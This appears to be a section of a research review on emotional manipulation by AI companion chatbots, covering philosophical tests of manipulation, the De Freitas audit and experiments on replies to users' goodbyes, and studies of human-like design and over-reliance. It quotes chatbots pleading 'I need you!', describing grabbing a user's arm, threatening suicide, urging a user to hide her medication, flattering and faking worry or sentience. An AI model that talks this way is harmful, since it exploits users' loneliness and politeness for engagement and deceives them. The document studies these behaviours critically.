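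Software can apply the same pressure through relational dark patterns. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) defines these as interface patterns that exploit the impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. While an ordinary dark pattern, such as a countdown timer in an online shop, exploits the tendency to overvalue scarce things, relational ones exploit habits that people need in order to have friends, such as returning kindnesses, making up after quarrels and confiding in people who confide in them.

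The team drew its examples from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI personas. It describes seven patterns:

| Pattern | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Baiting | Starts arguments, for example by accusing the user of not really loving it |
| Isolating | Encourages the user to rely on it instead of on other people |
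| Manufacturing intimacy | Makes fake confessions, or treats ordinary remarks as brave ones |
| Coaxing | Ends each reply with another question or offer |
| Soliciting care | Asks for comfort or company as if it had needs |
| Excessive validation | Praises or agrees with the user inaccurately or inappropriately |
| Gaslighting | Makes users doubt their own judgement and defer to it |

One user reported that arguments quickly used up the free messages, and the app then charged for more. Another described a companion that would interrupt cheerful chat with "Don't abandon me". This user sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad for ignoring what the chatbot said.

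These examples show that the patterns occur, but not how often, because the team selected them. Some also fit the definition poorly. A Character.AI persona told one user to stop taking psychiatric medication and hide the pills from her parents. That was dangerous, but it is hard to see how it benefited the product. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that users who lose confidence in their own judgement come to depend on the chatbot's, and that a company can charge for access to it, but this is speculative. They also count harmless offers, such as more ways to cook potatoes, as coaxing, though some users want these suggestions.

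The definition is better than its weakest examples, and it fits the cancellation message well. The message plays on the woman's fear of being alone with her worry, just when the company stands to lose her money, and gives her no information about whether the subscription is worth the price. The sleep course also fails the test, unless buying it would benefit her as well as the company. The question and the claim to worry are harmless by themselves on this test, but they help build the attachment that the cancellation message exploits. Attachment can keep customers even without such a message. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people who had grown fond of a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one.

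Nurses and salespeople are also paid to be warm, and nobody calls a nurse manipulative for asking about a patient's family, so profiting from warmth can't be enough to make it manipulative. Hiniker and colleagues' definition avoids this objection because the nurse's kindness serves the patient. They similarly accept designing chatbots for attachment when it serves a specific goal of the user's, but never for its own sake. For example, rapport may make a therapy chatbot more effective.

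The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship. This explains why the comparison with nurses has limits. Patients know that a hospital pays its nurses, but they also expect those nurses not to use what they hear at the bedside to sell things. A nurse who brought up a patient's dying mother to sell sleeping pills would violate those terms, however kind she was. Friendliness in a showroom misleads people less because they expect a salesperson to sell. A chatbot that talks like a nurse for weeks and then sells like a salesperson takes advantage of people's confusion between the two roles.

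### Indifference to the person's reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed none. A car salesman may believe that a car suits a customer perfectly and still manipulate him by telling him to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see it, if the salesman says this only because it sells cars.

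Reading the messages is not enough to apply this test. Two companies' chatbots might both ask, "How is your mother today?" One company may have included the question because it helps carers notice when they need a rest, and the other because messages that mention a relative get more replies. On Klenk's account, only the second company would be manipulating its users. Likewise, if the system recommends the sleep course because the woman has described weeks of broken sleep, and says so, it is pointing to a reason she has to take it. If it mentions her mother because that raises sales, it is manipulative even if the course would do her good.

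The cancellation message could have given her a reason too. "Your notes on your mother's treatment are stored here, so download them before you go" also brings up her mother as she leaves, but it gives her information she needs. "Who will you talk to?" seems to be there only because it helps keep her from leaving. The same is true of "I've been worrying", which gives her no reason to stay because the worry never happened.

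Klenk concludes that software that scans a chatbot's output for manipulative phrases is unlikely to be reliable, because the same words, such as "you promised to give it to me!", can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. An investigator would need to know why the message was there, from training objectives or records of product tests. Outsiders seldom see those, which makes this test hard to apply.

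Sometimes nobody has a reason for choosing a particular design. Companies run A/B tests, in which software shows different designs to different users and compares the results, and some systems then install the winner automatically. A manager who turns this feature on may want higher sales and never look at the design that produces them. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, as it does on Noggle's 1996 account, nobody has manipulated anyone. On Klenk's account somebody may have, because the design was installed for its effect and not because it informs customers. *Rethinking Manipulation* similarly argues that a website can have the function of influencing people in some way even if no one intended it to.

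Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) similarly argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can give people false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Hiniker and colleagues expect relational dark patterns to emerge as by-products of training for revenue. The objection that no one at the company intended the effect therefore works only against accounts that require an intention to mislead.

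A lack of intent to manipulate may reduce the blame, though not always by much. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. In 2024, Klenk described chatbots trained to influence users effectively as a possible future development. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on users' ratings, came close to that. OpenAI had not aimed for flattery, but it released the update despite some testers' doubts. Whether that was reckless is arguable, but the lack of intent doesn't settle the matter.

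The main weakness of the indifference account is its breadth. Klenk accepts that it covers parents who get a small child to do something by whatever means work, and says that such manipulation is often permissible. In his later paper, he also says that dressing up for an interview doesn't look like manipulation. Yet applicants choose smart clothes to make a good impression, so his definition seems to cover this too, unless the clothes reveal a reason for hiring, such as that the applicant takes the job seriously. A nurse's soothing voice raises the same difficulty, so the comparison with nurses counts against the indifference account if "manipulative" is supposed to imply "wrong". Klenk avoids the problem by denying that it does, but then showing that something is manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

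### Where the tests disagree

The table shows how each message fares, with "yes" meaning that it counts as manipulation.

| Message | False beliefs | Hidden influence | Weakness used for gain | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How is your mother today?" | No | Only if its purpose is hidden | Not by itself | Depends on why the system asks |
| "I've been worrying about your mother." | Yes, if she believes it | No, if she knows software doesn't worry | Not by itself | Yes |
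| "Who will you talk to about your mother if you go?" | Only if misplaced guilt counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The sleep course in our premium plan might help." | Only if it passes for a friend's advice | Yes, if the targeting is hidden | Yes, unless it serves her too | Depends on why the system recommends it |

A question asked for the woman's benefit passes every test, while a worthless sleep course fails them all if it is presented as a friend's advice and the company secretly times the offer to her exhaustion. The tests give the most conflicting results for the cancellation message, which is open about its purpose and need not contain anything false. It seems manipulative, and if it is, honesty and transparency are not enough to prevent manipulation. Legal definitions of manipulation vary, but a rule that only requires companies to disclose what their chatbots are and how they work would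 still allow this message.

No single test gives a satisfying answer for all four messages. The exploitation test comes closest because it classes the cancellation message as manipulative without condemning nurses, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that claims to worry and sells nothing. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The claim to worry is objectionable because it is untrue, and the cancellation message because it turns the woman's fear into a reason to keep paying. These faults call for different remedies, whether or not both count as manipulation.

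A chatbot could also manipulate the woman for her own good. It might say "I'd worry less if you saw a doctor yourself", and she might go. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at someone's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. A more common view is that there is a presumption against it, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, but that achieving the same end without it is still better. Here the chatbot's false worry is hard to justify, because it could truthfully tell her that she has mentioned chest pains twice and should have them checked.

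Sarah Buss is less troubled by manipulation in general. She points out that courtship often involves it, perhaps necessarily, and denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all such influence. This is a fair reason not to treat every kind of seduction as an injury. But in courtship, both people have something at stake and can be hurt. Monti and colleagues argue that such reciprocity is structurally impossible with a chatbot, however much emotion and attention the user puts in.

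All of these tests judge a message by what the user already believes, wants or has reason to do, but a long relationship can change those things. In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed the term "socioaffective alignment" for how well an AI system behaves within a relationship where the user's preferences shift through mutual influence. They were concerned with conflicts within one person, such as between comfort now and well-being later, or between a chatbot's company and ties with other people. Arianna Manzini and colleagues had taken a related approach in 2024, judging relationships with AI assistants by values that people expect of good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

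Suppose the woman keeps her subscription for a year and never sees an advertisement. The chatbot asks about her mother every evening, and she gradually stops ringing her brother, who used to ask. If she says she prefers it this way, she may be right, since her brother may have been no help. She may also have come to prefer it because the chatbot was always available and never needed anything from her. Nobody could tell which from a single message, so somebody would have to look at how her life had changed over the year.

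## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

Someone who types "I'm going to head off now" has said plainly what they want, which users seldom do. A reply that tries to keep them talking goes against that wish, and this is clear from the exchange alone. Most of the research on such replies comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp.

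About 11% to 20% of companion app users explicitly said goodbye when leaving, depending on the data set. The share was higher in long conversations and exceeded half on some apps, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In that article, De Freitas described the farewell as "a voluntary signal" that tempts any company whose income depends on engagement. Most people close the app without saying goodbye, so a manipulative reply to a goodbye can reach only a minority of conversations, though these include many of the longest.

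### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

To find out how the apps respond, the team had a simulated user exchange four messages with a chatbot and then send a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, starting a new account or conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by hand, and agreed almost perfectly. They identified six tactics:

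| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Replies per 1,000 goodbyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 74 |
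| Fear of missing out | Offers something to stay for | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on regardless | Another question about the earlier subject | 12 |

The last column covers the five apps that used these tactics. Its total of 401 is higher than the 374 manipulative replies because some replies combined tactics.

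The researchers found manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

The counts for the individual apps support an average of 37.4% across the five apps, but a 2025 version of the paper's abstract gives 43%. The higher figure may come from leaving out Chai as well as Flourish, which gives 43.4%, or the match may be a coincidence. The abstract of a newer version, which De Freitas presented at Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives "over one-third".

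The most common tactic, a reply like "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest. A friend might well say the same thing, and it would count as manipulation under few of the definitions philosophers have proposed. Excluding these replies, at least 246 of the 1,000, or about a quarter, would still count as manipulative. Replies in which the chatbot described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm, made up 5%.

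Flourish, an app built for mental health and well-being, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so its true rate is unlikely to be much above 1.5%. The researchers take this as support for their view that an app's purpose shapes how it behaves. One app is weak evidence for that, since Flourish may also differ from the others in its underlying model and instructions. But the result does show that an app can be designed to support people emotionally without manipulating them into staying.

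It is harder to judge how far the figures apply to other products. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Its own examination of five popular apps found substantial dark patterns in their interfaces but did not cover farewells.

### What one reply can do

The audit covers only what chatbots wrote. To test whether it worked, the team ran its main experiment in May 2025, in which 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then saw a message with an instruction to say goodbye and three ways to phrase it. The team randomly assigned them to six groups, which differed in Jessie's reply. One group received a neutral farewell, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", and each of the other five received one of the first five example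 lines in the table above. Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.

An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could either leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average, with the ratio to the neutral farewell in brackets:

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Words written | Seconds spent |
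|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 15.9 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 (15.7) | 17.4 (7.0) | 97.8 (6.1) |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 (6.9) | 16.1 (6.5) | 63.3 (4.0) |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 (6.3) | 13.8 (5.6) | 55.1 (3.5) |
| Premature exit | 0.98 (4.3) | 10.5 (4.2) | 43.1 (2.7) |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 (4.0) | 9.9 (4.0) | 41.7 (2.6) |

All five replies produced more engagement than the neutral farewell on all three measures, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The promise of "one more thing" had the largest effect by a wide margin. The researchers' headline claim that manipulative replies raise engagement "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages users sent after this reply. On average, they sent 15.7 times as many as after the neutral farewell. The researchers seem to have reported the increase, which is 14.7 times the baseline.

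These ratios are so large in good part because the baseline is tiny. Hardly anyone replies to "take care", so even one further message per person would be a fourfold increase. The "one more thing" line added about 82 seconds, and the plea not to leave added about 26. Those gains are trivial for one person on one evening, but they could add up across an app with millions of users.

The comparison also doesn't separate manipulation from people's tendency to reply when a conversation seems unfinished. The neutral farewell closes the conversation, while every manipulative line leaves something open, and participants could learn the "one more thing" only by writing back. An innocent question such as "Before you go, shall I save that recipe?" would probably also have drawn more messages than "take care". The experiment didn't test such a question, so it can't show how much of the effect is due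 to manipulation.

The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave. They might have stayed out of curiosity about the study's purpose. But they had already earned their $3 and did not know that the researchers would pay for extra minutes, so they had a reason to go that someone chatting at home in the evening may not have.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

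People might have stayed because they were enjoying themselves, which would make the replies seem less objectionable. After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each feeling.

Curiosity partly explained why "one more thing" made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that people protested in short bursts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. For the plea "I need you!", the effect through curiosity was negative, perhaps because neediness made people less interested in finding out more.

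The experiment randomly assigned only the chatbot's replies. Participants rated their feelings at the end, so someone who had stayed for five minutes might have concluded that they must have been curious. The lengths of their messages are consistent with the ratings, though. After "one more thing", people averaged fewer than five words a message, which fits replies like "Sure what is it?". After the chatbot described grabbing their arm, they averaged about ten.

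The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back, 50 for each line. Everyone in this sample who had received the "one more thing" line showed curiosity. A third of those who had received the line in which Jessie grabs the user's arm objected, and one wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Across the five lines, 75.4% said again that they were leaving. Much of the extra engagement was therefore people trying again to end the conversation.

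The researchers classed 42.8% of participants' responses as polite, including more than half of the responses to the plea and to "You're leaving already?". When Jessie asked one participant "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant assured it that it had been "more than enough". Another offered to talk again after eight that evening.

*Everything Counts* (2025), a close analysis of how people talk to voice-controlled machines, describes the same thing happening face to face. A man named Tom wishes a robot good day in French, and it asks whether he has to leave. He apologises and says he must go. When the robot asks again after his next goodbye, he rewords his answer to use the same verb as the robot, apparently to help it understand.

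These people were polite but did not report guilt, even though one item on the guilt scale asked whether they had felt like apologising to the chatbot. This resembles what Nass and Moon called applying social rules mindlessly. The best-known demonstration of politeness to desktop computers did not replicate, but people are evidently polite when a chatbot answers their goodbye with a question.

### Short acquaintances and long ones

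The researchers expected guilt to matter little because 15 minutes is a short time in which to form a bond. In a further experiment in June 2025, they assigned 1,160 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, to talk to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and to receive either a neutral farewell or the "one more thing" line.

The line again increased messages, words and time, and the length of the chat made no detectable difference. Among those who chatted for five minutes, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 after the line and 50 after the neutral farewell. Average enjoyment was 58 and 56, a gap that chance could easily produce. This is better evidence against enjoyment as the explanation than the mediation analysis, because it compares randomly assigned groups. Curiosity can work without a relationship, but comparing 5-minute and 15-minute chats provides little evidence about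 a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year. The experiment also did not test the lines that appeal to attachment.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at relationships that had lasted months or years. They interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", she recalled. When she logged in again several years later, the companion told her it had missed her.

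Guilt had no measurable effect in the experiment, but it was prominent in these accounts. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Other participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions. Needy messages may therefore affect people who have grown attached to a companion much more than they affect strangers. These accounts can't establish how common this is, because they come from only 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online.

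In the worst case, a 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a Character.AI persona that had become possessive, and it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Some ways of holding on to a user don't look like attempts to stop them leaving. The student's companion would send him off to school with good wishes and add that it wanted to hear that night "how it all went". This probably wouldn't fall under any of the audit's six categories. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy dynamics between people and AI, is stricter, and many kind goodbyes between friends would fail it too. It penalises unfinished threads that give the user a reason to return, along with cliffhangers, guilt and even "I'm always here for you".

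Chat logs also suggest that talk of love keeps people in a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied users whose long exchanges with chatbots had involved delusions. It found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer when the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The analysis controlled for how far along each conversation was, but someone already absorbed in a chatbot is more likely both to declare love and to keep typing, so the romantic messages may not have caused the longer conversations.

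### What it costs the company

Some participants in the main experiment complained on Reddit. One called the chatbot "possessive and clingy", and another said it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The researchers therefore asked whether manipulative farewells might do a company more harm than good.

In this last experiment, 1,137 Americans read one exchange on a fictional app, in which a user says goodbye and the chatbot answers with one of the five lines or with "Okay. That's all for now". On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 74 after the grab at the arm, 70 after the plea and 60 after the demand for an answer. Their intention to criticise the app to others followed the same pattern. The grab and the plea also made people more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued.

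"One more thing", the most effective line in the earlier experiments, had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures. "You're leaving already?" had almost none, although readers held the company somewhat more liable for it. But the readers were reacting to an imaginary app, and the neutral reply was curt enough to make a livelier one look good. Nobody has shown that real users leave Replika or Talkie because of how the app responds when they say goodbye.

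In an interview for Karpas's podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas said that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when it relies on fear of missing out. His own data support a weaker claim. Readers rated all five lines, including "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding it much. However, they were reading someone else's conversation and were asked about manipulation, which makes it easier to spot.

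Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. According to the abstract of the newer version, which also appears in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

### Whether anyone intended it

The researchers do not know whether these replies come from companies' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from neither. Some could be accidental. For the tests on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team randomly picked popular characters, which other users may have created. The persona that threatened suicide was one of these, based on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The threat may have come more from imitating that fiction than from any plan to keep a customer. Ignoring a goodbye can also be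 a malfunction. When Tom finally waved to the robot and said goodbye again, it answered "bonjour" and seemed to start over.

Accidents like these would explain some possessive replies, but not why a company leaves them in place. Chatbots can let people leave, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite does in a sample dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions. It gives a departing user the receipt they asked for and doesn't try to keep them there. The gap between PolyBuzz's 59% and Flourish's zero also suggests that companies have considerable control over the rate, whatever first caused the replies.

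A company that has seen these results can no longer claim not to know what the replies do, but it can also use the results to choose which ones to keep. De Freitas urged companies to reconsider such tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". If a company took the second suggestion and cared only about its own risk, it would drop the replies that plead with users or grab their arm, and keep the ones that offer "one more thing".

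## Do human-like features make people trust chatbots too much?

A line like "one more thing" can keep people in a conversation without making them believe anything the chatbot tells them. Belief matters more when someone wants advice. Suppose the woman whose mother is ill asks her chatbot whether two of her mother's medicines are safe to take together. Her trust is an attitude, the confidence she has in the answer. Her reliance is what she does with it, and whether that turns out well depends on whether the answer is right:

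| | She follows the advice | She ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified caution |

Over-reliance also includes using a chatbot for tasks it can't do well, but experiments usually measure it by whether people accept wrong answers.

More trust is not harmful in itself. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten and the woman alone would be right six times in ten, she does better the more she follows it, even though she will also follow more of its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people used a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, with no detectable difference in accuracy overall. So if a study shows only that a friendly chatbot gets higher trust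 ratings, we can't tell whether its users end up better or worse informed.

### A trust game in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first asked people what made a chatbot seem human, then ran a second study to find out how human-likeness affects users. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and told them they would be talking to an AI. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o, which the researchers adapted into four versions by setting its style and its sociability separately to high or low.

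The chatbot with the human-like style had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The one with the machine-like style had a robot emoji and answered quickly and evenly. The sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version that was both sociable and human-like in style 0.386 points more human-like than the version that was neither (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Each feature alone added about 0.2 points.

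Participants then played a trust game with the AI. Each had 100 points, which they could exchange for real money, and decided how many to send to the AI, knowing that the researchers would triple that amount and that the AI would choose how much, if any, to return. People who had talked to the most human-like version sent almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least human-like one (d = 0.002). Here, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

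An experiment with too few participants can miss a real difference, so the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen size. The data ruled out differences larger than d = 0.20, which researchers conventionally call small. However, the most human-like version did lead people to send more messages (d = 0.25). The chatbot also wrote more without being instructed to, so the chatbot and the user may have encouraged each other to continue.

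Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change either, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may explain the result. People can find a chatbot more humanlike without thinking it knows more or shares their goals.

This is good evidence that human-likeness doesn't automatically bring trust, but the game only tested whether a friendly manner would make players expect generosity from an AI they knew was trying to maximise its own points. That is a reasonable model of dealing with a chatbot that sells things, but a poor model of asking one about medicines, where the user needs to know whether the answer is true. A questionnaire did ask participants whether they trusted the AI's information, and self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall.

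The versions also differed only modestly in human-likeness. The difference was about half as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues produced between their two versions of Gemini, and it was statistically clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. A bigger difference might have affected trust.

The overall averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the human-like style without the sociability reduced all three. The researchers rightly call these comparisons exploratory. Each version had about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or more. With six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons with the least human-like version, there were also 108 comparisons in total, so some differences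 could be due to chance. The results justify a larger study in Brazil and Japan, but not yet designing chatbots differently for those countries.

### Voices, pronouns and warmth

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues found that adding a voice changed how people judged a chatbot's answers. They had 2,165 Americans put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Everyone received the same answers, apart from an opening that was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

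People who heard the voice rated the answers more accurate, but the voice did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The word "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, and had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The medication result is more worrying, since a wrong answer there could do the most damage.

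*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare 1,530 Americans from four generations. According to the abstract on the Google Research website, the voice consistently raised perceived accuracy across the generations, and "I" again had no general effect.

In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the system more human-like also rated it more trustworthy, but this doesn't show that human-likeness produces trust. The voice made the system seem more human without making it seem more trustworthy. Part of the correlation also comes from the questionnaire, because the human-likeness score included a rating of competence.

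Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, tested how a chatbot's warmth and competence each affect trust and how human-like it seems. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth, combined with low, medium or high competence. Fifty-eight people, most of them young adults, talked to every combination and rated each one on seven-point scales. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on human-likeness. Raising warmth from low to high increased human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6.

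Warmth increased trust, but only by about a quarter as much as competence did. Nearly all of the increase came between low and medium warmth, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier may gain a company little trust. A second group of 57 people talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Showing an understanding of the user's feelings raised trust by about half a point, but appearing to share those feelings made no detectable difference.

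### Accepting wrong answers

Ratings can't show over-reliance. To measure it, an experiment must include wrong answers that participants can accept or reject. People accept many wrong answers even from a chatbot with no added human-like features. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that models can present fabrications in the same fluent, often confident language as facts.

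Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm manner adds to the problem by having GPT-4.1 rewrite neutral answers in a friendly style. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions using either the warm or the neutral chatbot, which gave wrong answers to three of them. For example, it might claim that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could also search the web or consult other chatbots.

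When the chatbot was wrong, the warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of accepting the wrong answer would accept it about two times in three. This is direct evidence that warmth increases over-reliance, and the researchers present it as a main finding.

But warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.9 (p = 0.057). Only the result for wrong answers was below the usual threshold for statistical significance, 0.05, but the two results are too similar to show that warmth works differently on wrong answers. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong. With all the answers combined, the estimated effect was smaller and easier to explain by chance (p = 0.077).

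Warmth also didn't clearly make people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.347). Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a real loss of accuracy.

The warm manner had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

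Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from a public collection that chatbots had previously answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves. Real users therefore probably get wrong answers much less often than these participants did, and a general readiness to agree would do them less harm. They may also be less prepared for a wrong answer.

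Some human-like wording seems to make people rely on a system less. DeVrio and colleagues counted expressions of doubt among the features that make a chatbot seem human, and Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what such expressions do. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, which the researchers assigned at random, whether or not the answer was right:

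| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |

In the first row, agreement means that people happened to give the same answer as the AI they hadn't seen.

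First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement and increased their accuracy compared with answers that expressed no doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had effects in the same direction, but these were too small to be statistically significant.

The word "I" may not have made the difference, though. The two kinds of wording did not differ significantly from each other in either column. Within each group, expressing doubt reduced agreement more with the impersonal wording (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with the first person (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The first-person wording also didn't make the system seem more human-like. The doubt itself probably caused most of the effect.

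Some ways of showing doubt don't help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that displaying uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with an AI more often without helping them spot its errors. Chatbots also have to express doubt in the right places, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are.

### Why the results differ

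The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. In the medical experiment, when the system expressed doubt in the first person, people acted differently and were less willing to use it, but their ratings of its trustworthiness did not change. In the voice experiment, people thought the spoken answers were more accurate but were no less inclined to check them. A change in a trust rating is therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow advice, and the rating can stay the same when their behaviour changes.

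The topic of conversation may also matter. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied only everyday topics and warn that their results may not apply to medical advice, financial guidance or a crisis. In an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though it gave worse advice.

High stakes could also make people more cautious. Participants in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues were more inclined to say they would check answers about health and medication than answers about travel and careers. But people may not do what they say. Kim and colleagues found that participants who didn't see the AI's answers based their own answers on an internet search for about 93% of the medical questions. Among participants who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt, the figure was 19%, though many of them said they had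 used the links the system supplied.

Voice is another likely reason for the difference, since the six-country experiment used only text. Its finding on trust may not hold for a chatbot that talks. People in the voice experiment only rated answers, though, so its result isn't evidence that they would act on wrong ones.

The degree of human-likeness may also matter. Zhang and Abdullah (2026), in *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, report three experiments with 832 people in which decision outcomes were best at a moderate level of human-likeness and worse at lower or higher levels. If this pattern holds generally, a study that compares two versions of a chatbot could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on how human-like each version is.

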